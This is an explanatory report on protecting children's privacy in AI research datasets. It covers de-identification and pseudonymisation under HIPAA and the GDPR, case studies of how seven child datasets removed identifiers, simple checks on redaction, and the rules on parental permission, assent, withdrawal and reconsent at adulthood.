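# Privacy of children's images in AI research datasets: de-identification, consent and re-identification

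## How a child can be identified from a research image

AI researchers use photographs and videos of children, and their drawings, schoolwork and medical recordings, to train software to recognise faces, estimate ages, mark essays or read X-rays, and to study how children learn to see and speak. Some of this material comes from families who agreed to take part in a particular study. Some comes from scraping (copying websites automatically and in bulk), and nobody asks those families first.

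The privacy problem is whether someone who obtains an image can work out which child it shows. The law depends on the same question, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US health-privacy rules both largely stop applying to data that identify nobody, though they define such data differently.

### What one classroom photograph contains

In an invented photograph, Ella Marsh, aged seven, sits in a classroom and holds up a drawing of a volcano with her full name written in a corner. Her face is in focus. She wears a hearing aid and a jumper with the school crest, and a chart on the wall behind her lists the class's birthdays by first name. Her teacher put the picture on the school's website with the caption "Year 2 science day at Thornby Primary". A research team that copied it would also get its metadata, the data attached to an image: the caption, the file name,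 the web address, the date, the camera details and, if the teacher used a phone with location switched on, the coordinates of the classroom.

Ella's face and full name are direct identifiers because each singles her out by itself. Her school ID number would also be one if the school had used it as the file name. The other details, such as the school crest, birthday chart and hearing aid, are indirect identifiers, which narrow the search only in combination. They can identify a child quickly because schools group children by age and place. Suppose Thornby has 200 seven-year-olds. The crest narrows the search to the 50 at one school, the birthday chart to a class of 25, and the hearing aid probably to one child. Even if a team blacked out Ella's face and cropped out her signature, someone who knew the class would still know who she was.

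People often use several terms for such editing interchangeably, but they have different meanings. De-identification means removing or altering identifiers to make a person harder to recognise, such as by blacking out Ella's face, without guaranteeing that recognition is impossible. Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes while someone keeps the key or could rebuild the link. For example, the team renames the file "P017", and the project manager has a spreadsheet that lists P017 as Ella Marsh. The code does very little to hide who is in a photograph, since the face is still visible. Anonymisation means altering data so far that nobody can identify anyone by any means reasonably likely to be used. For this photograph, that might mean deleting the picture and keeping only a line of text, "25 children, 11 of them drawing". Re-identification means linking de-identified data back to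 a particular person.

### Legal tests of identifiability

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and certain other health organisations. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US health department (HHS), describes two ways for them to de-identify data. Under Expert Determination, a specialist in statistics concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier. The regulation's list, reproduced by UC Davis Health, includes medical record numbers, web addresses, finger and voice prints, and "full face photographic images and any comparable images", so Ella's photograph would not qualify while it shows her face.

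The list's age rule protects the very old but not the very young. An organisation must remove every part of a date except the year and merge all ages over 89 into one category, according to the copy that the University of Utah (2025) gives its researchers. A hospital can still state that a patient is three, though that age can narrow a search for a child with a rare disease just as an age of 95 can for an old man. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone (Diné College, 2024), so a clinic that knows it is publishing pictures of the only child in the county with a certain syndrome cannot rely on the list.

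Safe Harbor is easy to apply and check, but HIPAA often does not cover psychology laboratories or school websites. HIPAA also lets a hospital keep a code for re-identifying patients, so data that an American hospital correctly calls de-identified may be pseudonymised under European law.

The GDPR has no fixed list of identifiers. Under its Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. An assessor has to weigh the cost, the time and the available technology. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published draft guidance on applying this test, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

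Under the EDPB's draft, an assessor asks whether the information relates to a person, as a picture or video of someone plainly does, and then whether that person is identified or identifiable. A person is identifiable if somebody can distinguish them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without learning their name. The EDPB proposes three technical criteria for anonymity: nobody can isolate one individual's record, link it with other data about the same individual, or infer further facts about them. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail one need more analysis. The EDPB adds that re-identification tends to work better on individual records with many dimensions and high resolution, a description that fits photographs.

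Whether a child can be identified also depends on who sees the image. The EDPB cites an earlier case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that assessing whether a press release identified someone meant considering investigative journalists, because the release was intended for journalists. By the same reasoning, a team that posts children's photographs for anyone to download has to consider other parents at a child's school as well as engineers on other continents.

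The Court considered this further in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failed banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If Deloitte could not identify the commenters, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the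 SRB could identify the commenters. The case then went back to a lower court.

The ruling concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB reads the GDPR the same way. It gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on whether the institute itself has the means to identify the patients. An institute that receives a table of coded heart rates could therefore fall outside the GDPR. This is much less likely if it receives coded photographs, because a photograph is itself a direct identifier. Under the Court's reasoning, the hospital would still have to tell families where the pictures go. The judges added that a person's opinions are by nature closely linked to that person, which would seem to cover a child's essay too, though the case did not involve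 one.

The European Commission tried to write this relative view of identifiability into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under them, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that member states resisted the change from February onwards. The EDPB and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, supported them, and Wiewiórowski warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data."

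The Council of the EU's position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, keeps the existing definition. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the member states would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, so what the definition covers could still change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, says the pseudonymisation rules are meant to make AI training easier, and that companies could also train on personal data without pseudonymising them if they had a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. As of December 2026, the existing definition is still the law.

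### The main kinds of dataset

Laboratory and home video shows children at length and in private places. In SAYCam, a video dataset for research on early learning, three infants wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week from roughly six months to two and a half years of age. The cameras faced away from the infants, so the footage mostly shows parents, rooms and toys. Researchers get the footage through a restricted library with controlled access, meaning that it shares data only with approved people who accept binding conditions.

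Clinical images may not show a face. One widely used set, which anyone can download, has more than 5,000 chest X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. In images like these, the risk of identification comes from metadata and unusual anatomy. By contrast, a photograph used to diagnose a genetic syndrome has to show the child's face, because the doctor needs to see the facial features.

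Scanned schoolwork and drawings can identify a child because they often show the child's name and handwriting. Developmental psychologists avoided this problem at a children's museum in San Jose, California, where visitors aged two to ten drew on a touchscreen kiosk that recorded only their strokes.

Face-recognition datasets differ from all of these because their purpose is identification. Won, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Data Collection Methodology for Face Recognition in Preschool Children*, filmed 74 children aged two to seven at a South Korean daycare centre to build an automatic attendance check. They recorded about a minute or less of each child, using four cameras at once for the youngest, who could not turn their heads on request. Their database holds a number for each child and a numerical summary of the child's face, which the software updates as the child grows. Staff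 register the children's other details beforehand. The data are pseudonymised, but the key is in constant use because the system has to identify each child to take attendance.

Scraped photographs make up the largest collections. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, labelled 10,000 web images by hand to test software that detects minors, and found a child in 1,675 of them. The images came from a Google collection in which an automatic process had removed dates from the captions and replaced names with general words such as "actor". To protect privacy, Kireev and colleagues printed no faces in their paper, and they release web addresses and digital fingerprints of the files instead of the pictures. However, a web address may lead back to a page with the original caption, and web addresses are on HIPAA's list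 of identifiers. Releasing links does help families in one way, because other teams can't download a picture from its link once the owner has taken it down. Only about 68% of Google's links still worked in September 2024.

Won and colleagues also surveyed earlier face datasets, and these seven, their own included, contain young children.

| Dataset | Ages | People | Images | Whose agreement | Availability |
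|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET | 0–69 | 82 | 1,002 | Participants | Public |
| CLF | 2–8 | 919 | 3,682 | Parents | Private |
| NITL | 0–4 | 314 | 3,144 (2,144 in the text) | Parents | Private |
| Newborns | Newborn | 450 | 1,200 | Parents | Private |
| CMBD | 2–4 | 106 | 1,060 | Parents | Research use only |
| ITWCC | "5–32 months" | 304 | 7,990 | "Tacit" | Public |
| Won and colleagues | 2–7 | 74 (78 in their table) | 36 minutes of video | Parents | Private |

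The figures are not fully reliable, as the double entries show, and the age range for ITWCC, a set of child celebrities, is almost certainly a slip for five months to 32 years. The pattern is still clear. Researchers who asked parents for permission kept the data to themselves in all but one case, a set covering 106 children. The set with the most images is the one for which nobody asked permission. Won and colleagues call the agreement tacit because the pictures came from the internet and the people in them may request deletion. That is generous, since a publicist who puts out a picture of a child actor has not agreed to face recognition, and the child did not agree to either use of the picture.

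The survey dates from 2022, and the public datasets have grown since. Kireev and colleagues list five, including Juvenile-80k, which has 80,000 images. Two of the five contain only AI-generated faces, including the largest, HDA-SynChildFaces, with 188,000.

### Why children differ from adults

An adult can read a consent form and refuse, but a parent, school or hospital decides for a child. Researchers may also seek the child's own agreement. Although Won and colleagues consider parental permission essential, they argue that a child's privacy should not depend on what other people want. They conclude that researchers should keep the data confidential even after a parent has given permission.

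Children's faces change as they grow, so an old photograph may become harder to match each year. Won and colleagues cite findings that recognition gets worse as the time between two pictures increases, and they finished all their filming within two months for that reason. But researchers who want to keep recognising a child have to keep collecting images, and a series taken over several years can make the child easier to match despite these changes. CLF, the largest of the permission-based sets, contains at least four images of each child, gathered over an average of 4.2 years.

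The risk of identification may also grow with time. A picture of Ella at seven could still be in circulation when she is seventy, and nobody can say what matching software will be able to do by then. The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically, but this does little once thousands of people have downloaded a dataset, because the organisation that released it no longer holds the only copy.

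### Who might try to identify a child

A classmate, neighbour or teacher can identify a child without any technology. They can recognise the jumper, the classroom or perhaps an object in the picture, so hiding the child's face does little to stop them. Usually they mean no harm, but some classmates are bullies. A relative may be more dangerous, for instance a parent whom a court has barred from contact, because that person has old photographs, a strong motive and only one child to look for.

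People who work in research may also be able to identify a child. Project staff hold the key to the codes, and a scientist at another university may recognise a patient or a friend's daughter by accident. Journalists have the skill and time to identify people, as the Court of Justice recognised. A company with a face-search engine could connect Ella's picture with others while processing images in bulk, without any particular interest in her. Strangers with sexual or financial motives may start from any clear face, or from a caption that includes a school and a first name.

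These people can use only the data that reach them. The EDPB accepts that an assessor can ignore anyone who has no realistic way of getting the data, so controlled access reduces both the legal and the practical risk. It does not prevent misuse by insiders or accidental recognition by people who have access.

### Kinds of evidence

Project documentation (papers, consent forms, data descriptions) records what a team removed and what it told families. It is good evidence of intentions and ordinary practice, but it will not mention identifying details the team overlooked, such as a name in the background of an image.

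In controlled experiments, researchers take images of people whose identity they already know, hide or age the faces, and measure how often software or human viewers still match them correctly. The results are specific to the matcher, image quality and pool of candidates in that experiment, and newer software can be more accurate.

Auditors examine public datasets and count identifying details, such as names in captions. An audit can prove that a dataset contains pictures of identifiable children, but it does not establish that anyone has misused the pictures. Auditors usually check a small sample, so the number of cases they report is a minimum.

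The only evidence of who objected, how long removal took and where copies survived comes from the few cases in which an institution withdrew a dataset. These cases involve collections that attracted attention. If a stranger recognised a child and told no one, it would not appear in this evidence, so nobody knows how often that happens.

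## What research teams remove before sharing children's images

Teams that publish datasets of children's work usually say in the paper what they removed, often in an ethics statement near the end. Parents, reviewers and other researchers rely on that account because they never see the originals. Some teams list each step, while others say little more than that they "anonymized" the images.

### KidsArtBench, step by step

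*KidsArtBench* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, December 2025) gives one of the more detailed accounts. The dataset contains 1,046 artworks by children aged 5 to 15, most of them at schools in eastern China and some at summer camps. Twelve art teachers scored the works on nine qualities, such as realism and imagination, so that researchers could test whether AI models judge children's art as teachers do.

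The consent forms told families the team would collect a picture, an age band, a written statement and, optionally, a title. The team then rejected any work that carried identifying marks, included an identifiable photograph or lacked consent. Before giving anyone access to the rest, it removed direct identifiers, turned ages into bands, covered signatures by hand, gave each work an untraceable ID and screened the written statements.

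Suppose Ella had submitted the volcano drawing from the invented photograph. The team would delete her name from the submission record, replace "seven" with an age range, cover the signature in the corner and give the file a code. They would also make sure that her note about the picture did not mention Thornby Primary. A stranger who downloaded the dataset would have little chance of finding her. But the dataset would still contain the drawing itself. Her teacher, who had it on the classroom wall for a term, would immediately know it was hers, and so would anyone who had seen it on her mother's social media page.

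Ye and colleagues rejected some works for their identifying marks and covered the signatures on others, but their ethics statement does not explain how they decided between the two or give the number of signatures found or works rejected. Children write their names in places where an adult may not look, such as the side of a boat or a birthday banner. The ethics statement also mentions screening the children's statements but not the teachers' comments, which the team published in Chinese and English. The risk that these comments name a child is small if the teachers never knew the children's names. The consent forms described withdrawal rights, but if nobody can trace an ID, a family that wants to withdraw has to show the team which drawing is theirs.

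Ye and colleagues accurately call the result de-identified. Their list is good evidence that they had a procedure, and it is specific enough for others to check, since even one signature left in the public files would show that they missed something.

### Whether the licence can forbid re-identification

Ye and colleagues release the data under the MIT License, with added terms that forbid re-identification, high-stakes uses and unauthorised redistribution. The MIT License, a short notice normally used for software, lets anyone who obtains a copy use, change, share and sell it "without restriction", provided that every copy keeps the notice. The ban on unauthorised redistribution directly contradicts this. The combined terms are better understood as a custom licence that borrows the MIT text, and how far they bind people depends on how they got their copy.

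Someone who downloads the files from the project's own page, where the extra terms appear beside them, has probably accepted those terms, although courts may disagree about how prominent they must be. A colleague who is forwarded the folder has not accepted them, and if the folder contains only the standard MIT notice, the colleague has written permission to do almost anything with the files.

Copyright could still bind the colleague, because it applies even to people who never signed anything. But it controls copying, and a person can recognise a child's drawing without copying it. The copyright also normally belongs to the child who made the drawing, so the team can pass on only the permission that the family gave. Data protection law may be more useful, because anyone who systematically puts names to the drawings is handling personal data, whatever licence came with the files. However,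 the GDPR exempts purely private activity, which would cover most curious classmates.

The terms will probably restrain university researchers, who answer to ethics boards and journals, but they will do little to stop someone who has a reason to look for a particular child. The team chose GitHub, a public code-sharing website where people can download files without signing for them, so it can't know who holds a copy or ask for one back, as it could under controlled access.

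### Homework and drawings in other datasets

For *DrawEduMath* (2025), Baral, Lucy and colleagues started with about 60,000 pictures of handwritten answers from American pupils who used ASSISTments, an online learning platform, and sampled 15 for each of 188 mathematics problems. Undergraduate assistants cropped each picture to the mathematics and put dark rectangles over anything identifying that remained, such as a pupil's hands. Cropping removes more than covering a name would, including the desk, the room and often the top of the page, where pupils tend to write their names.

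Three mathematics teachers then described the images for the dataset, and the team asked them to flag any identifying details the assistants had missed. The other teams mention no second check by different people in their privacy statements. The teachers described 2,376 images, and the team dropped 346 that were too blurry or failed the identity check, leaving 2,030. Baral and colleagues do not give separate counts for the two reasons, so the share of images in which the teachers found identifiers the assistants had missed could be anywhere from almost zero to about 15%.

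For *PsyDraw*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 290 drawings from a Chinese primary school for "left-behind" children, whose parents have moved away for work. Each child drew a house, a tree and a person, and an AI system looked for signs of psychological distress. It marked 90 of the children as needing professional attention. Zhang and colleagues write that they removed all personal identifiers before the analysis and that the developers saw only the drawings, but they do not explain who removed the identifiers or how.

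The pupils' own psychology teachers then judged whether each report fitted the child, so someone must have kept a record of which drawing belonged to which pupil. Zhang and colleagues call the drawings anonymised, but in the terms used here they were pseudonymised. This was reasonable, since the school needs to be able to trace a screening result back to a child in distress. But it means there was a list connecting 290 named children to AI-written opinions about their mental health. Zhang and colleagues are also inconsistent about who consented. They list "teachers and students" in one place and schools, teachers and guardians in another.

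*HG-Bench* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drew on the largest pool, 1,489,278 images of Chinese pupils' homework, to test whether AI models can locate each answer on a page. The images came from scanned answer sheets and from an app where members of the public upload photographs of homework. Zhao and colleagues describe all the images as anonymised but do not explain how. They do explain how they removed blank pages, illegible pages and pages with teachers' marks, using automatic checks and then manual ones.

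The word "anonymised" is doubtful here. According to an appendix, the team checked that no test page also appeared in the training data by comparing the images' digital fingerprints and matching their user IDs and capture times, so the images still had those details attached at that stage. The ID may have been a random code, but it would still connect all of one user's pages, and the company behind the app could presumably match it to an account, which makes this another case of pseudonymisation. The team's main protection is withholding the homework pictures, which stay with a commercial data provider. It publishes the positions of the answers with coded identifiers.

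### Copies that leave before publication

A dataset's licence covers only the official release, but teams may also send pictures to companies whose AI models they use. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o analyse the 290 drawings. Zhao and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Google through the companies' own online services, which meant sending each company about 900 pages of children's homework (500 test samples averaging 1.8 pages each). Neither team's ethics statement covers what the companies may keep.

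Children's work can also become public through a paper's illustrations. Zhao and colleagues state that they do not release individual student work, but their paper reproduces several pupils' pages as examples. Zhang and colleagues instead illustrated their paper with drawings from the internet, one of which includes a hanging figure. This protected the pupils at the school, but the people who made those drawings may not have expected them to appear in a paper about psychological distress.

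### Releasing measurements and keeping the recording

Editing out identifying details works reasonably well for a page of sums but badly for a video of a toddler, because researchers want to study the face and voice. Some teams therefore keep the recording private and release derived features, which are measurements computed from it.

*ASD-FEAT* (Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, October 2026) describes a dataset of measurements taken from clinic videos of 318 children, many of them younger siblings of autistic children. Researchers filmed the children between 2009 and 2019, at up to six ages from 6 to 36 months, in three-minute sessions of play with a parent or an examiner. The paper covers 1,886 of these sessions. For each video frame, the dataset gives the positions of 68 points on the child's face and 56 around the eyes, the direction of gaze and the activity of facial muscles. It also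 includes a spectrogram, which records how strong each band of sound frequencies is over time. Human coders marked when the child smiled, made a sound or looked at a face. The release gives each child's sex, age at each visit and autism diagnosis, but no birth dates.

Liaqat and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to reconstruct a recognisable child from the facial points. The points contain no skin, hair or eye colour, and the team chose 68 of them over the hundreds that newer software can track, partly because a denser map might make re-identification easier. They also argue that the spectrogram is too coarse to identify a speaker easily. They admit that some risk remains, and they reasoned from the features without trying to match or reconstruct anyone.

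The reasoning is more convincing for the face than for the voice. The spectrogram has 112 frequency bands and a new reading every five milliseconds, or about four million numbers for a three-minute session. Speech-synthesis software routinely produces natural-sounding speech from less detailed spectrograms, with 80 bands and longer time steps. If a parent called the child by name during play, the name may still be in the data, and the paper's discussion of disclosure risk doesn't mention any search for spoken names. The licence bans reconstruction and any sharing of the features alongside rebuilt audio or video, so the research team evidently thought someone might try to rebuild the recordings.

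The access rules are unclear too. Liaqat and colleagues describe an open-access licence with no data use agreement, but also write that Zenodo, the public repository that will host the files, will manage access through its "approved procedures".

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced their recordings much further in *MindTS-MMD*. They filmed 60 Chinese children aged 6 to 12 with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics, while the children responded to pictures, stories and questions meant to evoke particular emotions. For each answer, the dataset contains 25 numbers about the face and movement and 18 about the sound. Each number summarizes a whole answer, so nobody could replay a child's voice or face from them.

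The dataset also includes transcripts of what the children said. Staff removed or masked names, places, schools and hospitals by hand, but the rest is the children's own accounts of, for example, what makes them angry. The transcripts were the most useful part of the dataset for recognizing emotions. A language model that read only the transcripts picked the right one of seven emotions 73.9% of the time, against 64.3% for a simple model using face and movement measurements and 57.8% for one using sound measurements. The test involved only six children, so the exact gaps mean little. Each record also notes whether the child had a tic, where in the body and how often. These notes are indirect identifiers because classmates know a child's tics.

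Wang and colleagues published only group averages for medication, length of illness and severity score, because individual details could identify a child in a group of 60. Their Data Usage Agreement bans re-identification and linking the records with other datasets. The records also contain references to the original recordings so that the team can trace them internally. The dataset is therefore pseudonymised for the team, even if outsiders cannot identify anyone.

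Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, release human annotations without any video. Their dataset, NEST, has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of young children with caregivers or other children, each about 12 seconds long. The questions ask, for example, who is looking at whom and what prompted a reaction. The clips come from three sources, and the team treated each according to how its owners already share it:

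- For 316 clips from YouTube, the team publishes the questions, the video's ID and the 12-second window. Anyone can then watch the clip on YouTube.
- For 736 clips from CHILDES, an archive of recordings from child-language studies, it publishes the same details, but a researcher has to register with the archive to see the video.
- For 156 clips from FIND, a coaching programme for parents and other caregivers, it publishes nothing at all, and it did not run commercial models on them through outside companies' services.

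Huynh and colleagues state that children may remain recognisable in the source videos, and their release does not hide them. Like the web addresses that Kireev and colleagues release, it makes no new copies, so new users cannot use it to reach a video that has been taken down. But it directs people to a specific 12 seconds of video of a real child and describes the child's behaviour.

### What researchers can do with each kind of release

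Researchers can still use altered images to answer new questions. Anyone can run a newer model on the KidsArtBench drawings, score them on a quality beyond the original nine, or dispute a teacher's mark. But removing details limits some research. Age bands are too broad for studying how drawing changes from one year to the next. Cropping also makes test images cleaner than teachers' classroom photographs, which will include thumbs, names and parts of other worksheets, so a model that does well on DrawEduMath has not been tested on photographs like these.

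Derived features limit later researchers to what the original team chose to measure and to the software it used. Liaqat and colleagues improved their accuracy in detecting where children were looking by 10% when they replaced their first gaze measurements with those from a better program. They could do this because they had the videos. People who have only the released features cannot make the same kind of improvement when a better program appears. The dataset includes confidence scores that show where the face tracking was poor, but its users cannot run the tracking again or watch the sessions to label a behaviour that the coders ignored. For example, the dataset does not include the positions of hands and arms, although repetitive movements such as hand-flapping are a well-known sign of autism.

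Removing identifying material allows teams to publish data that might otherwise stay private. Parents who would never agree to put a video of their two-year-old's autism assessment online may accept a table of coordinates, which researchers can still use. Liaqat and colleagues predicted autism diagnoses with 76.2% accuracy from behaviours that software had detected in the features, compared with 81.3% from behaviours that human coders had identified. MindTS-MMD supports research on emotion and tics in a group for which little shared data existed, but researchers cannot use it to compare children who take medication with those who do not.

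Releasing annotations without videos allows the most faithful research as long as the videos remain available. Huynh and colleagues list which of their results outsiders can repeat. The public part covers 87% of the questions, enough to rerun the main comparison of models in full, but nobody outside the coaching programme can check the results on the programme's videos. The public part will also shrink as people delete videos, so researchers who run the same test a few years apart may get different scores. HG-Bench is an extreme case of this approach because the published answer positions are of little use without the homework pages.

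Altering the image seems the better choice for a drawing or a page of sums, because a careful team can remove most of what would let a stranger identify the child, although the handwriting remains. For video of a small clinical group, sharing derived features is safer than sharing blurred footage. Blurring the face would destroy much of what the researchers need and still leave the voice, the body and the room. How much safer the features are depends on how far the team reduces the recording. MindTS-MMD keeps 18 numbers about the sound of an answer, while ASD-FEAT keeps millions of numbers.

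### Whether anyone checked the removal

The table sets out what each team reported.

| Dataset | Removed or withheld | By hand or by software | Measurement of misses | Terms of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KidsArtBench | Signatures, other direct identifiers, exact ages | Signatures by hand, the rest not stated | None in its ethics statement | MIT License plus a ban on re-identification |
| DrawEduMath | Surroundings, hands, names | By hand, with a second check by teachers | Failures counted together with blurry images | Public, on terms worked out with ASSISTments |
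| PsyDraw | "All personal identifiers" | Not stated | None reported | Code public, prompts withheld |
| HG-Bench | Identifying information, homework images | Not stated | None reported | Answer positions and coded IDs only |
| ASD-FEAT | Video, audio, birth dates, exact ages | Software computes the features | Reasoned argument, no test | Non-commercial licence that bans re-identification and reconstruction |
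| MindTS-MMD | Video, audio, individual clinical details, names and places in speech | Software for the features, hand for the transcripts | None reported | Data Usage Agreement that bans re-identification and linkage |
| NEST | All video, and everything from the coaching programme | Withheld rather than altered | Not applicable | Non-commercial licence for annotations, video from its original hosts |

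The fourth column is nearly empty, and a team's statement that it removed identifiers does not show that it succeeded. These teams did test other parts of their work. Wang and colleagues measured the delay between sound and picture (23 milliseconds on average) and the share of video frames in which the software found the face (97.6%). Zhao and colleagues had two people mark the same 50 samples and reported how closely their boxes overlapped. Ye and colleagues had two more teachers rescore part of the collection. The privacy statements in the same papers contain no equivalent figure for the removal of names and signatures.

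Even a small error rate can leave identifiers in many images when a collection is large. If the de-identification process behind HG-Bench missed identifiers in one image per thousand, about 1,500 of the source images would still contain them.

A simple check is to have someone who did not do the redaction look through a random sample of the finished images. If that person examines 300 and finds no names, the share of all the images that still show a name is very probably below 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. For KidsArtBench, that would mean at most about ten of its 1,046 drawings.

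Two people can also estimate how many names they both missed. Suppose each searches the same 1,000 drawings independently. One finds 40 names, the other finds 45, and 36 names are on both lists. The second person found 36 of the first person's 40 names, or 90%, so the second person's 45 names are probably about 90% of the total. That makes about 50 names in all. Together they found 49, so about one is left. The estimate is too low if some names are hard for everyone to see, such as one in faint yellow crayon.

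Neither check would show whether a classmate could recognise the drawing. For derived features, the team would need a different test. It knows which sessions belong to the same child, so it could measure how often software matches them correctly using only the released numbers. ASD-FEAT would suit this test well because it includes repeated visits by the same children.

Lack of time is a poor reason to skip the basic check. One person could look through 300 drawings in five hours at a minute each. By comparison, the twelve teachers who scored KidsArtBench practised for an average of 24 hours each before they began.

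## How consent and withdrawal work for child participants

When a team shares an unaltered recording of a child, the family's protection depends on the terms it agreed to and on whether it can withdraw consent. Withdrawal can mean ending participation, or revoking permission to keep, share or use the data. If a family only stops visiting a laboratory, the laboratory may often continue using the data it already has.

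### Parental permission and assent

The main US rules on research with people are in title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and Subpart D covers children. The rules apply to research that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs or funds, and many universities also follow them for other studies. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) checks each study before it starts.

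Researchers normally need both parental permission, which is a parent or guardian's agreement to the child's taking part, and assent, which is the child's own agreement. According to *§ 46.402 Definitions* in the eCFR, the U.S. government's online edition of its regulations, assent must be affirmative, so a child who merely fails to object has not given it. For example, a two-year-old does not assent just by leaving a head camera on.

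Subpart D, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), requires the board to determine that researchers have made adequate provisions for seeking children's assent. It sets no minimum age, so the board considers the children's age and maturity. The board can let a study go ahead without assent if the children are too young to consult, or if the study offers an important health benefit that they could not get elsewhere. It can also waive assent whenever it could waive an adult's consent, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Filming children at play offers no such health benefit, so a child old enough to understand the question can normally refuse.

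Some projects set their own age bands for assent. *Colorectal Centre of Excellence (COCOE) Registry* (Hill, St-Louis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Montreal hospital's register of children born with either of two bowel conditions. The register holds clinical records and no photographs, but its consent rules are unusually detailed. Children aged about 7 to 12 give assent aloud or with the help of pictures, and those aged 13 to 17 give it in writing.

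The US rules cover researchers who deal directly with a person or obtain identifiable private information. HHS counts information as private if, for example, someone provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not become public. A picture on a school's open website usually doesn't count as private, so a team that scrapes it can often proceed without asking anyone's permission.

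### Leaving a study and getting the data back

An American participant can leave a study at any time without penalty. The researchers must then stop testing, filming and contacting that person for the study, and stop collecting new private information from schools or doctors. They may keep and analyse what they already have, even if it identifies the participant, as long as the analysis falls within the plan the ethics board approved. HHS set out this interpretation in 2010.

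The researchers may choose to do more. HHS gives the example of a researcher studying a community's social networks who agrees to drop all the data about one participant. However, in drug and device trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, data collected before a withdrawal must stay in the study database, according to NIH, the US government's medical research agency. Outside such trials, whether an American family can have a video deleted therefore depends mostly on what the consent form promised.

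Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a person can withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make the research team's earlier use of the data unlawful. Under Article 17, the person can then have the data erased unless the team has another legal ground for keeping them. A research exception in the same article lets the team refuse to the extent that erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

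Whether the exception applies depends on the study. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours of home video from 100 families, and one family wants its ten hours deleted. A model trained on the other 990 hours would work about as well, so the team could hardly claim that the deletion would seriously impair its research. A team that had filmed five children with a rare syndrome would have a stronger case for keeping the recordings its results are based on.

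Many European families cannot use Article 7, because their signature on a consent form is not the legal ground for using their data. Universities often rely instead on research being a task in the public interest, and ask for consent because research ethics requires it. A family can still leave such a study, but leaving does not by itself oblige the university to erase any data. The family would have to object under Article 21, and the university could refuse if it needed the data for that public task. Parents can find the legal ground in the study's privacy notice, but few are likely to know that it matters.

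Recital 65 of the GDPR describes the right to erasure as especially relevant to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks and later want their data removed. They can still use this right as adults.

### When the child comes of age

Parental permission is no longer a valid basis for research once the participant becomes an adult. OHRP, the HHS office that oversees the US rules, advises researchers to seek the participant's own consent at that point for any continuing contact or procedures, unless an ethics board waives it. HHS says a parent's permission and a child's assent are not equivalent to an adult's consent.

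Asking participants to consent again as adults is straightforward while a study still invites them in for tests, but harder for stored video, which researchers can analyse for decades without meeting them again. Johns Hopkins requires new consent from participants who enrolled as children unless its review board grants a waiver, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Obtaining Informed Consent from Adults Who Were Children When Enrolled* (2025). The board considers waivers for minimal-risk research that the team could not practicably do without one. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) asks participants to consent again at 18, but not if only data analysis remains, according to its *Change in Subject's Status*. Under CHOP's rule, researchers who only analyse archived childhood recordings would not have to ask the people in them for consent as adults.

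Databrary, the restricted video library that holds SAYCam, also gives researchers a reason not to ask child participants for new consent when they turn 18. Its *Ethical Data Sharing* offers wording for ethics applications which states that federal policies do not require new consent if getting it is impractical or increases the risk to participants. Contacting participants at 18 does create a risk, because the laboratory has to keep a list connecting their names to their videos for years, and someone could steal or misuse that list. But the wording does not mention that an ethics board has to grant the waiver. A laboratory that destroys its list early also makes it impractical to get new consent, which it can then cite as a reason for not asking.

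Practice varies just as widely with stored tissue. Relias Media's *Does Use of Biospecimens From Children Require Reconsent When They Are Adults?* reports that one US board made a sample bank destroy children's samples when the children turned 18, without letting it first ask for their consent, while other boards let banks keep using identified samples. In Montreal, Hill and colleagues will stop collecting data when a participant turns 18 but will keep existing data in de-identified form without renewed consent, which they say Quebec's privacy law allows.

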